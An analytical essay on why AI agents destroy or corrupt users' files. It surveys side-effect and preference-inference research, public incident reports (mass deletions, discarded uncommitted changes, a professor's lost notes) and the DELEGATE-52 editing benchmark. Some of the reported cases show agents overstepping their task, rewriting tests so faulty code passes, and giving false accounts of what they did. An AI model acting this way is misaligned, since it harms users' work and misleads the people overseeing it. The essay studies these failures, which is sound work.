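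They therefore returned to the baseline of inaction from the start, which had led to offsetting in some earlier tests. The agent gets full credit for a future task if it can do the task as well as a copy that had done nothing, so it gains nothing by saving the sushi. They proved that when actions have predictable results, this removes the incentive to interfere. In the approximate version, interference fell from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

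Doing nothing can also cause harm. Amodei and colleagues give the example of suddenly stopping while carrying a heavy box. An agent that stops halfway through restructuring a script may leave Mara with code that doesn't run.

### From penalties to permissions

These formulas are now mostly of historical interest for language-model agents. Nobody can list every possible state of a real project folder, and a language model doesn't normally calculate a reward for each one as it works. It has also learned much from human writing about what people value, so it needn't be indifferent to everything a request leaves out. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the structure of attainable utility preservation but replaces its calculations with scores from overseers, such as smaller models, and adjusts the strength of the penalty as the agent works.

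*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) drops the measure of distance altogether and checks whether the user authorised each change:

$$CD(\tau)=W(\tau)\setminus(A_{explicit}\cup A_{implicit})$$

$\tau$ is the record of what the agent did, and $W(\tau)$ is the set of changes it made. $A_{explicit}$ contains the changes the user authorised, and $A_{implicit}$ contains a few bookkeeping changes that come with them. The remaining changes are $CD$, or collateral damage. Mara's own edits can't count against the agent, because they aren't in its record. But someone has to spell out what each request permits, which is hard for a request like "clean this up". In the test, an ambiguous request authorises no changes until the agent has asked.

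Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. On ambiguous tasks, they acted without asking 38.8% of the time, despite instructions to ask. The rate of unauthorised changes was 12.8% among runs that achieved the user's goal, but this includes ambiguous tasks, which had no real goal to achieve. On the clear tasks it was 4.1%.

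The most frequent unauthorised actions included replying to emails, commenting on tickets and creating calendar events. These actions add things, so they look more like overeager help or misread scope than a preference for clean final states. But the test included no tidying tasks, so it can't show what the same models would do with a folder of drafts.

The idea of reversibility has also survived in simpler forms. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes POLAR, a system that blocks tool calls with effects that are hard to reverse. It also describes a common standard for connecting tools to models, which lets developers label a tool as destructive, though the labels are only advisory. Some developers also train models with rewards for leaving users' edits alone.

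### Reading wishes from the state of a folder

An agent might also work out what to protect by looking at what people have left intact. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that enters a room where a woman called Alice has been living with a fragile vase. The vase is still whole, so Alice has probably been taking care not to break it. In a similar example from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a robot sees a spotless carpet beside a paved path and can infer that people have been avoiding the carpet.

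The method considers the different things Alice might want and asks how likely each would have made the present state:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\tau}p(\tau\mid\theta)$$

Here $s_0$ is the state the robot finds, $\theta$ is a set of weights for how much Alice likes or dislikes features such as broken vases, and $\tau$ stands for each possible past that ends in $s_0$. Starting from a mild prior assumption about the weights, the robot looks for those that best explain $s_0$. It then adds these weights, $\theta_{Alice}$, to the weights of its assigned task, $\theta_{spec}$, to get $\theta_{final}=\theta_{Alice}+\lambda\theta_{spec}$, where $\lambda$ sets how much the task counts.

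In gridworld tests, the robot avoided the vase and didn't interfere with a moving toy train. It also inferred from apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples picked. But it broke a vase that stood where Alice would never have walked, because finding that vase intact was no evidence of what she wanted.

This limitation matters a lot for mess because a draft stays in a folder if nobody does anything, whereas a vase on a busy route stays whole because people take care. Before looking in the folder, an agent might give each draft a 50% chance of being wanted. If the owner always keeps the drafts she wants and throws away 95% of the others, a draft still there has a 95% chance of being wanted. If she throws away only 10% of the others, the chance is 53%, and the agent has learned almost nothing.

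The model of Alice's behaviour supports this too. It assumes that she nearly always picks the better action when the difference is large, but acts almost at random when it is small. Deleting one old draft would save Mara only a few seconds, so not deleting it is weak evidence that she wants to keep it. Moving two tables into a folder called `together` took deliberate effort, so it is much stronger evidence that she wants them there. An agent reasoning like this would protect her arrangement more firmly than her leftovers, which seems right to me, though it could still discard a leftover she needs.

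How long the robot assumes Alice has been active also affects what it infers. When the researchers overstated this time, the robot still inferred correctly what to leave alone, but it became worse at inferring what she wanted done. If it believes she picked only two apples in 100 steps, it may infer that she doesn't care much about apples. Similarly, an agent could conclude that Mara has lost interest in an experiment she left half-run for a month, when she is actually stuck.

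A request to tidy is evidence that the owner doesn't want everything left as it is. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes chores as ways we want our houses to be different. Wishes inferred from the existing state of the world usually favour the status quo, while the request favours change, and adding the two together doesn't settle which leftovers the request covers. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot could tell the owner about such conflicts and ask her what to do. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extended the inference method to more complex simulations, but concluded that the state of the world can't completely replace a stated goal.

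### Choices that can't be reversed

Economists have studied a similar problem: whether to destroy something now or wait until its value is clearer. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked this about developing wild land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model with two periods. The owner can develop the land now or preserve it and decide again later, knowing more. The value of keeping that choice open is

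$$E[\max\{B(0,x),B(1,x)\}]-\max\{E[B(0,x)],E[B(1,x)]\}$$

$B$ is the benefit in the second period, where 0 marks preserved land and 1 marks developed land. $x$ is whatever the owner doesn't know yet, and $E$ is the average over the possibilities. The first term is the average result if the owner learns $x$ before choosing, and the second is the best average result if she chooses without learning it. The difference is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

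For example, suppose there is a 3% chance that Mara will need a draft, and that having it would then save her 120 minutes. Otherwise, if she keeps it, she will lose 5 minutes to confusion over the next year. On average, keeping it loses her 1.25 minutes ($0.03\times120-0.97\times5$), so if she had to decide today, she should delete it. But if she will know next month whether she needs it, she can wait and keep it only if she does, which saves her 3.6 minutes on average. Waiting is better as long as a month of clutter wastes less than 3.6 minutes.

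This extra value disappears if Mara won't learn anything by waiting. The OECD, an international economic organisation, lists the chance to learn as a condition alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. The value also depends on whether a deletion is final. Mara's two old drafts are in Monday's commit, so she could restore them after deleting them, but she couldn't restore the notebook.

### Two hundred old drafts

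In a larger invented example, a folder holds 200 old drafts. Each has a 3% chance of being needed, and rewriting a missing one takes 120 minutes. On average the owner will need six, so if the agent deletes them all, the owner will spend an average of 720 minutes rewriting. If the agent archives them instead and each takes 5 minutes to retrieve, that average falls to 30 minutes. Tidying saves the owner 10 seconds per draft, or about 33 minutes in total.

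The table shows the expected minutes gained or lost compared with leaving the drafts where they are, assuming archiving takes no more work than deleting. Deleting everything is clearly a bad idea with these numbers, but archiving gains only 3 minutes.

| Assumption | Delete all | Archive all |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original numbers | −687 | +3 |
| Chance of need is 0.1% | +9 | +32 |
| Chance of need is 6% | −1,407 | −27 |
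| Rewriting takes 10 minutes | −27 | +3 |
| Tidying saves 2 minutes per draft | −320 | +370 |
| Owner can find only half of the archived drafts she needs | −687 | −357 |

Archiving is better than deletion in every row, but whether it is better than doing nothing depends on numbers that an agent would mostly have to guess. With the original times, archiving is worthwhile only if the chance that the owner will need the item is below about 3.3%, and deletion only if that chance is below about 0.14%. The case in the last row is probably the most realistic worry, since an owner who doesn't know about the archive won't look in it.

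The 3% is also an average, and the drafts may differ widely. Perhaps 190 of them are worthless and the other 10 each have a 60% chance of being needed. An agent that could tell them apart could safely delete the 190. But if it also deleted one of the 10 by mistake, the expected loss would be 72 minutes, more than twice what tidying the whole folder saves.

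## Public reports of lost work

People learn about real losses mostly from bug reports, forum posts and news stories, usually written soon after someone has lost something they needed. These reports can show that a kind of loss happens, and sometimes how, but not how often.

### A collection of 290 reports

The 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 are issues on GitHub, where the developers of several coding agents take bug reports. The rest come from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of security flaws (11). Anthropic's Claude Code accounts for 97 reports, OpenAI's Codex for 61, the code editor Cursor for 37, Google's Gemini for 32 and Microsoft's Copilot for 28.

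Not every report describes a loss. The researchers classed 158 as incidents, with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack, and the other 83 as weaknesses, which are flaws with no demonstrated harm. Many of the weaknesses are complaints about approval prompts, such as Codex repeatedly asking permission for edits its user had already allowed.

The researchers first labeled 100 of the reports by hand and defined the categories. They then had an AI agent label all 290, compared its labels with their own for the first 100, and reviewed its output while refining the definitions. Their description of the method doesn't include a rate of agreement, so small differences between categories probably mean little.

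The damage figures cover only the 207 incidents and exploits. Leaks of passwords, keys and other secrets made up 17% of the damage, and the rest was overwriting and deletion. In 42% of these reports, the harm reached beyond the project folder, into system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%). Keeping an important draft in a different folder therefore gives only modest protection if the agent can reach that folder too.

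In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as made-up recovery steps. Just after erasing the contents of a file, Copilot assured one user that no problems had occurred. An owner who reads only the agent's closing message could easily miss a loss like that. But all of these cases went wrong, and some are staged attacks designed to go unnoticed, so the 68% doesn't measure how reliable closing messages usually are.

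In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, some or all of the affected work could not be recovered. All of it was lost in 23% of cases, and part of it, such as uncommitted work, in 17%. Another 31% were easy to repair, often with a single Git command, and the remaining 29% took considerable effort.

### What the labels can and can't separate

The researchers looked for causes in all 290 reports and could assign several to one report. The model was a cause in 168, the harness in 218 and the user's review of the agent's actions in 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. One user approved the deletion of configuration files several times without reading the prompts.

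The most common model fault, with 76 reports, is what Zhong and colleagues call a "wrong goal", where the agent pursues something other than what the user asked for. The next, with 50 reports, is "wrong scope", where the agent oversteps its task. In 38 reports, the agent ignored an instruction that was still in its context.

"Wrong scope" matches one of the four candidate explanations fairly well, but "wrong goal" covers very different behaviours. One agent deleted files it should have archived, which might reflect a tendency to tidy, while others cheated by rewriting tests so that faulty code would pass. The researchers, who wanted to know where safeguards fail, had no category for tidying. They went on to build YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes for review.

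Their one-line descriptions of the 290 reports help a little, though the individual cases are more informative. About a dozen of the descriptions mention cleaning up, clearing out, reorganising or removing something superfluous. The true number is probably higher, because a single line often leaves out what the user had asked for.

### Slips with links and variables

In September 2026, Claude Code deleted about 48,000 files from a developer's Windows project. The developer had asked it to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, which relies on a TechRadar story. The agent did most of the work successfully, but while rebuilding a test environment it encountered junctions, which look like folders but only point to a folder somewhere else.

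To delete a folder, a program usually enters each subfolder and deletes the files it finds. When it reaches a junction, it should remove the pointer without following it. The agent's program treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted the files there. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes this to a cleanup script that the agent had written itself, and reports that 48,218 files were deleted in 103 seconds. At about 470 files a second, watching the screen would have done little to limit the loss.

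The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, and SC Media UK describes the history as unrecoverable. Commenters on Reddit criticised the developer for having no remote backup. A repository kept only on Mara's computer would also fail to protect her drafts if the agent damaged it.

The developer had reportedly told the agent to modify only the copy and leave the original alone. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, adds that nobody has independently verified the account. If it is right, the deletion looks like a technical slip. The agent seems to have been aiming at the copy, so it probably didn't misread the scope of its task, and a preference for clean final states doesn't explain deleting thousands of files that were still in use. Zhong and colleagues list an earlier case in which Claude Code followed junctions while removing spare working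 copies of a project, and permanently deleted folders from the user's Windows profile.

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted users' files through a different error. OpenAI acknowledged "a handful" of cases, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. These users had given the model full access to their computers, without a sandbox to limit what its commands could reach. The variable `$HOME` normally holds the location of a user's home directory, where most of their own files are. The model tried to change it to a temporary directory and ended up wiping the real home directory.

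An agent might point `$HOME` at a temporary directory so that a program it is testing writes its settings there. But if the new value applies to only one command, a later command that deletes `$HOME` will delete the user's files. That may not be exactly what happened, but the deletion would look reasonable to an agent that was treating `$HOME` as the path to its own temporary files.

Two developers had complained publicly that their files were permanently lost. OpenAI called the error an "honest mistake" but accepted that it shouldn't happen even in unprotected mode, and said it was adding safeguards. Its explanation, a mixed-up variable, deserves some weight because the company can examine logs that outsiders can't, but OpenAI also has an obvious interest in making the error seem harmless. Its documentation for the model describes destructive actions that the model took instead of asking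 the user, so a mixed-up variable may not fully explain the error.

Agents have deleted other home directories in similar ways. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, also from Tom's Hardware, attributes the loss to a collision between variables. Zhong and colleagues' list has about eight entries in which an agent wiped all or part of a home directory, although some may describe the same event. In one case the agent was trying to delete a file named `~`, which is also the standard shorthand for the home directory.

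The list also includes a mistake that destroyed documents rather than code. Anthropic's Cowork copied a set of files from iCloud, Apple's online storage, and then deleted the originals. The copies were empty because the files on the disk were only placeholders for documents stored online. The user lost 110 sensitive legal documents. Checking the file names would not have revealed the loss, because every name was present in the new location.

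Several of these agents were deleting something they had created or had misidentified as their own. Removing temporary files is usually good practice, but an agent that does it more often has more chances to delete the wrong folder. A tendency to clean up could therefore make these mistakes more frequent, although the damage in each case came from a wrong path or a wrong assumption about what the path contained.

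### Work left out of a pull request

In 2026, a Cursor user posted *Composer 2 deleted pending changes*. The user had about 20 changed files, only some of them related to the program's interface, and asked Composer 2, a model in Cursor, to put the interface, style and table changes into a pull request (a proposal to add changes to a shared project). Composer 2 did this correctly but deleted the other changes. The user estimated that three quarters of the progress made in that conversation was lost.

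The user had expected the agent to stash the other changes or save them on a backup branch, a separate line of commits. The user asked, "Was this on me for how I asked to make that PR?" Someone apparently on Cursor's staff replied that the user wasn't at fault, that the request was valid and that the agent should have preserved the other work. That person also added the case to an existing record of the same problem, so this user was probably not the first to have it.

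The reply suggested several ways to recover the work. One was `git reflog`, which lists recent positions in the project's history, but it can't restore changes that were never committed, and these apparently weren't. Another was to look for a stash, in case the agent had made one. The editor's local history was perhaps the best hope. But the user had already built a different solution, which turned out better than the lost one. Someone else might have needed the original for comparison.

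The agent understood which changes belonged in the pull request, so misread scope doesn't quite fit. It seems to have treated everything else as having no value, much as the robot treats the vase. To make a pull request from only some of the changes, an agent has to get the others out of the way, and deleting them works as well as stashing them. A preference for a clean folder would produce the same result, so we can't tell from this case which explanation is right.

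Zhong and colleagues list a very similar incident in which Codex, running GPT-5.2, discarded a user's unrelated uncommitted changes for the sake of a "clean" pull request. Programmers routinely call a pull request clean when it contains nothing irrelevant, so the word does not necessarily mean that tidiness was the motive. The agent could have produced a clean pull request without touching the user's other work.

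### Duplicates and things that seemed unnecessary

Zhong and colleagues describe another Cursor user, who did ask for tidying. The editor's protection against deletion had blocked a legitimate cleanup of duplicate files, so the user turned it off. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The researchers cite the case as an example of how a rigid rule can lead people to work with no protection at all.

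It is unclear whether the user recovered the files. In the running text, the researchers cite a plea for help on Cursor's forum from a user whose agent had crashed after the deletions and destroyed the chat history and checkpoints needed for recovery. But their list attributes the 90% figure and the disabled protection to a different source, a blog post about how its author recovered a project.

An agent told to delete duplicates went far beyond that task when it removed 90% of a project. This looks more like misread scope or a malfunction than a preference for order. The agent may also have misidentified which files were duplicates. In another entry, a user told Claude to remove a directory only if it was empty, and Claude deleted it even though it held unique files.

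Several shorter entries in the researchers' list come closer to a pull towards tidiness:

| Agent | Task | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Reorganise a folder | Years of teaching resources, including files that fitted no category and that it should have archived |
| Claude Code | Restructure commits | Every file with changes not yet in the index; it then offered old files as a recovery and deleted everything again |
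| Gemini | Clean up | A backup of the Git folder with local history, which the owner could recover only from a filesystem snapshot |
| Gemini | Compare data files | The user's files ending in `_new.json`, despite an instruction not to change other files |
| Codex | Not stated | A 2,200-line code file that it considered unnecessary; the owner had offline backups |

The teaching resources that fitted no category may have been like the papers on the desks of Kidd's interviewees, who had not yet decided what to do with them. But the user had asked for a reorganisation, so the agent was trying to tidy whether or not it also preferred things tidy.

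The last two rows are stronger evidence of a preference, because the user apparently hadn't asked for any tidying. The files ending in `_new.json` also weren't interfering with a comparison, and the instruction ruled out touching them. We would expect this behavior if models treat leftovers as defects in themselves. Still, the agent could have mistaken the files for its own temporary files, since an agent might well give a working copy a name like that. We also have only a single line about the Codex case, so we can't tell whether the owner had asked for unused code to be removed.

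Other entries count against the idea that these agents have a general preference for clean final states. Claude Code wrote 1,489 lines of documentation that its user didn't want and had a rule against. Copilot, running Claude Haiku 4.5, created dozens of unwanted text files although the user had told it not to. Such a preference should have made both agents less likely to add unwanted material. A narrower preference for results that look complete might explain both the extra documentation and the missing drafts, but it's hard to think of an incident it couldn't explain.

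### Files rewritten from a fragment

Some losses look like condensing or tidying but probably come from the way agents edit files. An agent can change one passage or rewrite the whole file. If it rewrites a long file after reading only part of it, everything it didn't read is lost. Zhong and colleagues list several such reports about Gemini, in which long project logs lost most of their history. They attribute one of these losses to compression of the agent's context.

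In other reports, Gemini replaced unchanged code with a placeholder such as "rest of methods", and Codex replaced a 20,000-line file with a short snippet. The results were shorter than the originals but not tidy, so they fit the fourth explanation, an inability to preserve content while editing, much better than a preference for tidiness.

One report more clearly involves condensing. A Codex user asked it to read a folder, and it overwrote a research document with summaries. Undo didn't work. Reading requires no changes, so the agent clearly exceeded its task, but the one-line description doesn't make clear whether it replaced the document deliberately or saved its summaries under the wrong name.

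Sometimes the fault lies in the agent's software rather than the model. One version of Cline, another coding agent, lacked a check in its code and deleted the last file it had edited once the task was complete. Users might well have blamed the model for an overzealous cleanup.

### A syllabus and a year of notes

In early November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes on constitutional law, then went to lunch. In a social media post the next day, quoted in PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026), he wrote that Claude had deleted "a year of con law lecture notes and my current syllabus".

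Baude also posted a screenshot of Claude's message to him. According to Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), Claude said that it had accidentally deleted a file called "Fall 2026 FINAL syllabus" and all the class notes from 2023 in the top-level folder. It had found one wrong page reference but hadn't edited the notes.

Claude reported the deletion before Baude noticed it, and asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox, the online storage service, or wanted Claude to try. Baude recovered everything from Dropbox. Claude responded fairly well to a bad mistake by the standards of the 290 reports, in which most agents whose reaction was known carried on unaware.

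The cause remains unknown. Cross notes that neither the Claude model nor the interface that gave it access to the files is public. An urge to tidy seems an unlikely cause, because the request didn't involve tidying and the syllabus was a finished document with "FINAL" in its name. Claude would have had to misread the scope of the request extremely badly to delete files when asked to correct page numbers. The missing notes shared a naming pattern and a location, so a command meant for temporary copies may have matched the originals too, but this is a guess that only the command log could confirm.

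Claude's own explanation does little to identify the cause. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes it as saying, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness." Claude Code also apologised after deleting the 48,000 files, and *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) quotes it in the title. A model composes an apology from the conversation and from what it has learned about how people apologise. If it can see the command it ran, it may correctly identify a wrong path, but "carelessness" is a word people use when they apologise and doesn't explain what went wrong.

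Agents also invent explanations. Zhong and colleagues list a case in which Claude Code broke a rule against committing changes and then made up a justification, and another in which it described a safety measure that had never existed. If an agent deleted some drafts and then said they looked messy, or blamed a typing error, its explanation would therefore be poor evidence about whether it prefers clean final states.

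### Who reports a loss

These cases are not enough to calculate how often AI assistants destroy work. Zhong and colleagues found 158 confirmed incidents over roughly two years, among products with millions of users, but nobody knows how many sessions those users ran or how many losses they never reported. One entry can also represent several losses. After Codex deleted more than 370 gigabytes of one user's files, at least eight other people reported the same fault. Nor can the counts be used to rank products by reliability, because a popular agent with a public bug tracker will collect more complaints than an equally unreliable agent without one.

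Dramatic losses, such as a professor's syllabus or a 700-gigabyte home directory, are reported more widely than a missing comment. This probably makes technical slips look more important than they are, since a wrong path can destroy an entire disk in seconds, whereas an agent that tidies too eagerly may remove only a few files at a time. Programmers are also overrepresented in the sources, because someone who uses an assistant to reorganise a diary or a novel is less likely to file an issue on GitHub.

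The study's collection ends in March 2026, and some of its reports concern models from early 2025. The later incidents show that newer models still lose people's files, but not whether this happens more or less often than before.

The researchers also excluded reports in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action, a limit that matters especially for tidying. The exclusion is sensible in a study of misuse, because an agent that deletes what it was told to delete has followed its instructions. But if Mara had written "delete the old drafts" and regretted it a month later, the study would have left out her complaint. Requests like "clean this up" are harder to classify. The collection includes some of them, but a user who asked for a cleanup and got one may not think of the result as a fault to report.

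Losses that are easy to miss, such as the removal of Mara's doubt about rain, are the hardest to find this way. To detect them reliably, someone has to keep the original and compare it with what the assistant returns.

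## Controlled tests of editing and reorganising documents

DELEGATE-52, a test by Laban and colleagues, makes that comparison automatically. A model edits a document, then receives an instruction that should reverse the edit, and a program checks how much of the original has survived. The 25% corruption over 20 edits mentioned earlier comes from this test. None of its tasks is a request to clean up, so it is mainly relevant to the fourth explanation of what happened in Mara's folder, that models can't reliably preserve content while they edit.

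### A ledger split and merged

DELEGATE-52 covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and music notation. The researchers prepared about six work environments for each kind, 310 in all. Each contains a real document from the web, several possible editing tasks, and some files on the same subject that the tasks don't need. The documents are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. (Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes, and 4,000 of them make roughly 3,000 English words.)

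One environment contains the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. A round trip with this ledger has three steps:

1. The model receives the ledger and splits it into separate files, one for each category of expense.
2. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the model receives those files and merges them into one ledger in order of date.
3. A program compares the merged ledger with the original.

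A perfect model would return the original ledger. If the model drops a transaction in the first step, it can't restore that transaction in the second, because it no longer has the original.

The researchers chained ten round trips, or 20 interactions, each starting from the previous result. They switched between tasks, so a later round trip might convert the ledger's amounts to euros and back. They define the reconstruction score after $k$ interactions as

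$$RS@k(s)=\mathrm{sim}(s,\hat{s}_{k/2})$$

where $s$ is the original document and $\hat{s}_{k/2}$ is the version that comes back after $k/2$ round trips. The function $\mathrm{sim}$ measures their similarity from 0 to 1, which the results show as a score out of 100.

Each kind of document has its own similarity function, which first breaks the document into parts. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40% of the score, and tips the other 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't lower the score, but changing 200 g to 800 g lowers it a lot. So a score of 75 doesn't mean that a quarter of the words are missing.

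Cruder measures were poor substitutes for the scores. When Laban and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how well documents had been preserved, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in scores among documents that came back at roughly the right length. Model judges also tended to overrate documents that looked right but contained serious errors, so an owner shouldn't be very reassured if a second model finds nothing missing.

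The score measures whether content survives the round trip. It is a poor measure of whether the files in between were sorted correctly, which is important when reorganising documents. If the model puts a hotel bill in the food file, merging the files still returns the bill to the ledger, and the score is perfect. An agent could misfile half of Mara's folder in the same way without lowering its score.

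### What 19 models kept

All 19 models lost content, half of it on average. The table shows scores for six of them. A severe failure is a drop of at least 10 points in a single round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a severe failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
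| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The researchers call a model ready for a kind of document if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 19 models, was ready for 11 of the 52 kinds of document.

The score after one round trip is a poor predictor of the final score. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after the first round trip but 16 points apart by the end. The damage can also vary from one round trip to the next, so the final score can't be calculated from the first loss alone. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 points in the first round trip and only 0.6 in the last, and ended with 71.5%. If it had kept 94.3% of the remainder each time, as it did in the first round trip, it would have ended with $0.943^{10}$, or about 56%.

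The loss slowed partly because most environments had fewer than ten tasks, so some tasks were repeated. Laban and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5.4 repeat a single task ten times. It ended with about 87 points, compared with 67 on the same documents when the tasks varied. The model can't have been learning from practice, since it started every session afresh. Apparently, a new kind of edit damages a document in new ways and does more harm than repeating an old one.

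Averaging probably contributes as well. If half of the documents lost nothing and the other half lost 11.4% in every round trip, the average loss in the first round trip would be 5.7%, as with GPT-5.4. The average loss would then shrink as the fragile documents had less left to lose, and 65% of the content would remain after ten round trips. Something like this seems to have happened, since 45% of GPT-5.4's runs never had a severe failure.

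The loss slowed but didn't stop. When the researchers extended the chain to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4 fell below 60.

People who think by sketching face a greater risk. In a small trial with six photographs, the best of nine image models scored 30 after 20 interactions, and none reached 65 even after the first round trip. The trial didn't test sketches, but there is no obvious reason to expect models to preserve them better.

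### Mostly a few bad edits

Severe failures caused at least 80% of each model's losses, including about 81% of GPT-5.4's and 86% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Stronger models had these failures less often and later in the chain, and between failures they often returned the document nearly intact.

This pattern makes it hard for an owner to judge how much checking is enough. Someone who inspects the first five edits closely and finds nothing wrong would reasonably start to relax, and the sixth might then damage a quarter of the document. The pattern also means that very few owners have losses close to the average.

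Laban and colleagues separated deletion from corruption by counting the elements in each document before and after. If a ledger of 100 transactions comes back with 95 and scores 80 out of 100, they attribute 5 of the lost points to deletion and the other 15 to corruption, meaning transactions that are present but wrong. Deletion accounted for 70–73% of the damage by two weak models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% of the damage by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

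The method slightly overstates corruption, because the count doesn't change when a model drops one transaction and invents another. In a second analysis, the researchers labelled individual failures by type, and the models looked more alike, with deletion making up 28% to 43% of each model's failures. In both analyses, the strongest models mostly damaged content that they kept.

This counts against the idea that a preference for clean final states explains the losses. Such a preference should lead to missing material, especially repeated or unfinished material, but it wouldn't turn a correct amount into a wrong one. Skipped work doesn't explain much either. In a sample of over 12,000 edits, the models attempted all or part of the instruction in 94% of cases, and even the worst results mostly came from real attempts.

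Corruption may also be worse than deletion because it is harder to notice. If an agent drops Mara's line about the dry weeks, her notes get shorter and she might notice. If it changes the line to say that dry weeks are "not as bad", the notes look complete, and she may well come to believe she wrote it.

### Length, spare files and reorganising

As the fourth explanation predicts, losses in DELEGATE-52 grew with the length of the document and the number of edits. In a separate experiment with five kinds of document, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 after 20 interactions on documents of about 1,000 tokens, but 59.9 on documents of about 10,000 tokens. The gap was 7 points after one round trip, so a short trial would have missed most of the effect.

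The spare files also lowered scores. For the Hack Club ledger, they include the organisation's list of accounts and its expense reimbursement policy. Without these files, GPT-5.4's final score rose from 71.5 to 77.8, and three other models gained between 3 and 8 points.

This is a decent argument for tidying, or at least for keeping leftovers away from the agent while it works. Mara could do that without deleting anything by telling the agent which files to read. The benefit may be larger in her folder than in the test, because the researchers chose spare files that couldn't be confused with the document, whereas two old drafts of the same introduction are easy to mix up.

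Reorganising seems to be harder for models than making small local changes. The researchers analysed 14,973 single round trips by GPT-5.2, labelling each task with the operations it required. Scores tended to be lower when a task involved splitting and merging (a correlation of −0.080) or classification (−0.076), and higher when it involved string manipulation, such as changing the format of a name (+0.068). They suggest that a model splitting a document has to keep track of all of it, and can drop or misplace something.

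Putting a folder in order consists largely of classifying, splitting and merging, but these operations correlate only very weakly with scores. The correlation for splitting, −0.080, accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Scores varied more visibly with the number of operations. The average fell from 94.0 for tasks with one operation to 82.6 for the few tasks with five, and a request like Mara's could easily involve five.

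### How close this comes to real work

People don't normally split a ledger by category and then merge it again, or do and undo edits like this for ten tasks in a row. But the individual edits are plausible, because the researchers wrote the tasks by imagining what an auditor or a treasurer might ask for. They included the reversals only for scoring, so that they could compare the final document with the original.

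That requirement excludes the edits that matter most to Mara. Deleting, condensing and rewriting for style all discard information, so they can't be reversed and checked against the original. Some of the included tasks are reversible only because the instructions tell the model to keep a record, such as a file listing the original order of the sections. Few people who want their notes rearranged would think to ask for one. These records and the precise instructions make the test easier than ordinary tidying.

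In other ways the test is harder than real use, because many tasks involve the whole document and nobody looks at the result between edits. A real treasurer, for example, would probably notice that the travel expenses had vanished and ask for them back. The test also has no human comparison, although a person with a spreadsheet and ordinary cut-and-paste would presumably lose very little.

In a follow-up note, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the Microsoft researchers describe DELEGATE-52 as a deliberate stress test and say that commercial systems can reduce the damage with extra checks and specialised tools. That is plausible, but the note doesn't measure the reduction, and Microsoft sells such systems.

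### Whether better tools would help

In the main experiment, the model received the files as text and wrote out new versions. The researchers also tested four GPT models with a simple harness that let them read, write and delete files and run Python code. With these tools, the models lost 6 more points on average, and GPT-5.4 ended at 68.3 instead of 71.5. Most of the difference was already present after the first round trip, so the tools seem to have caused some early mistakes without making the later decline much steeper.

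Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected to this in an online discussion of the paper by Laban and colleagues. He pointed out that a model that reads a file and then writes it all out again is still reproducing the whole document, with an extra step. Modern coding agents have tools that change a single passage instead.

Armin Ronacher, another programmer, explains how such a tool works. The model supplies the file name, the old text and the replacement text. The harness checks the request before making the change. If the check fails, the model gets an error message and usually tries again. The rest of the file stays unchanged because the model never has to reproduce it.

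Willison's objection is strong for small corrections but weaker for reorganising. If an agent only has to fix a date in the ledger, replacing that date is clearly safer than writing out every transaction again. But to split the ledger by category, the agent has to get every transaction into a new file, and a tool for replacing passages doesn't do that. A short program could copy the lines, and the models could have written one. GPT-5.4 edited by running code in about 45% of cases. However, the researchers had avoided tasks that a short program could handle alone, so the model still had to read and interpret the text.

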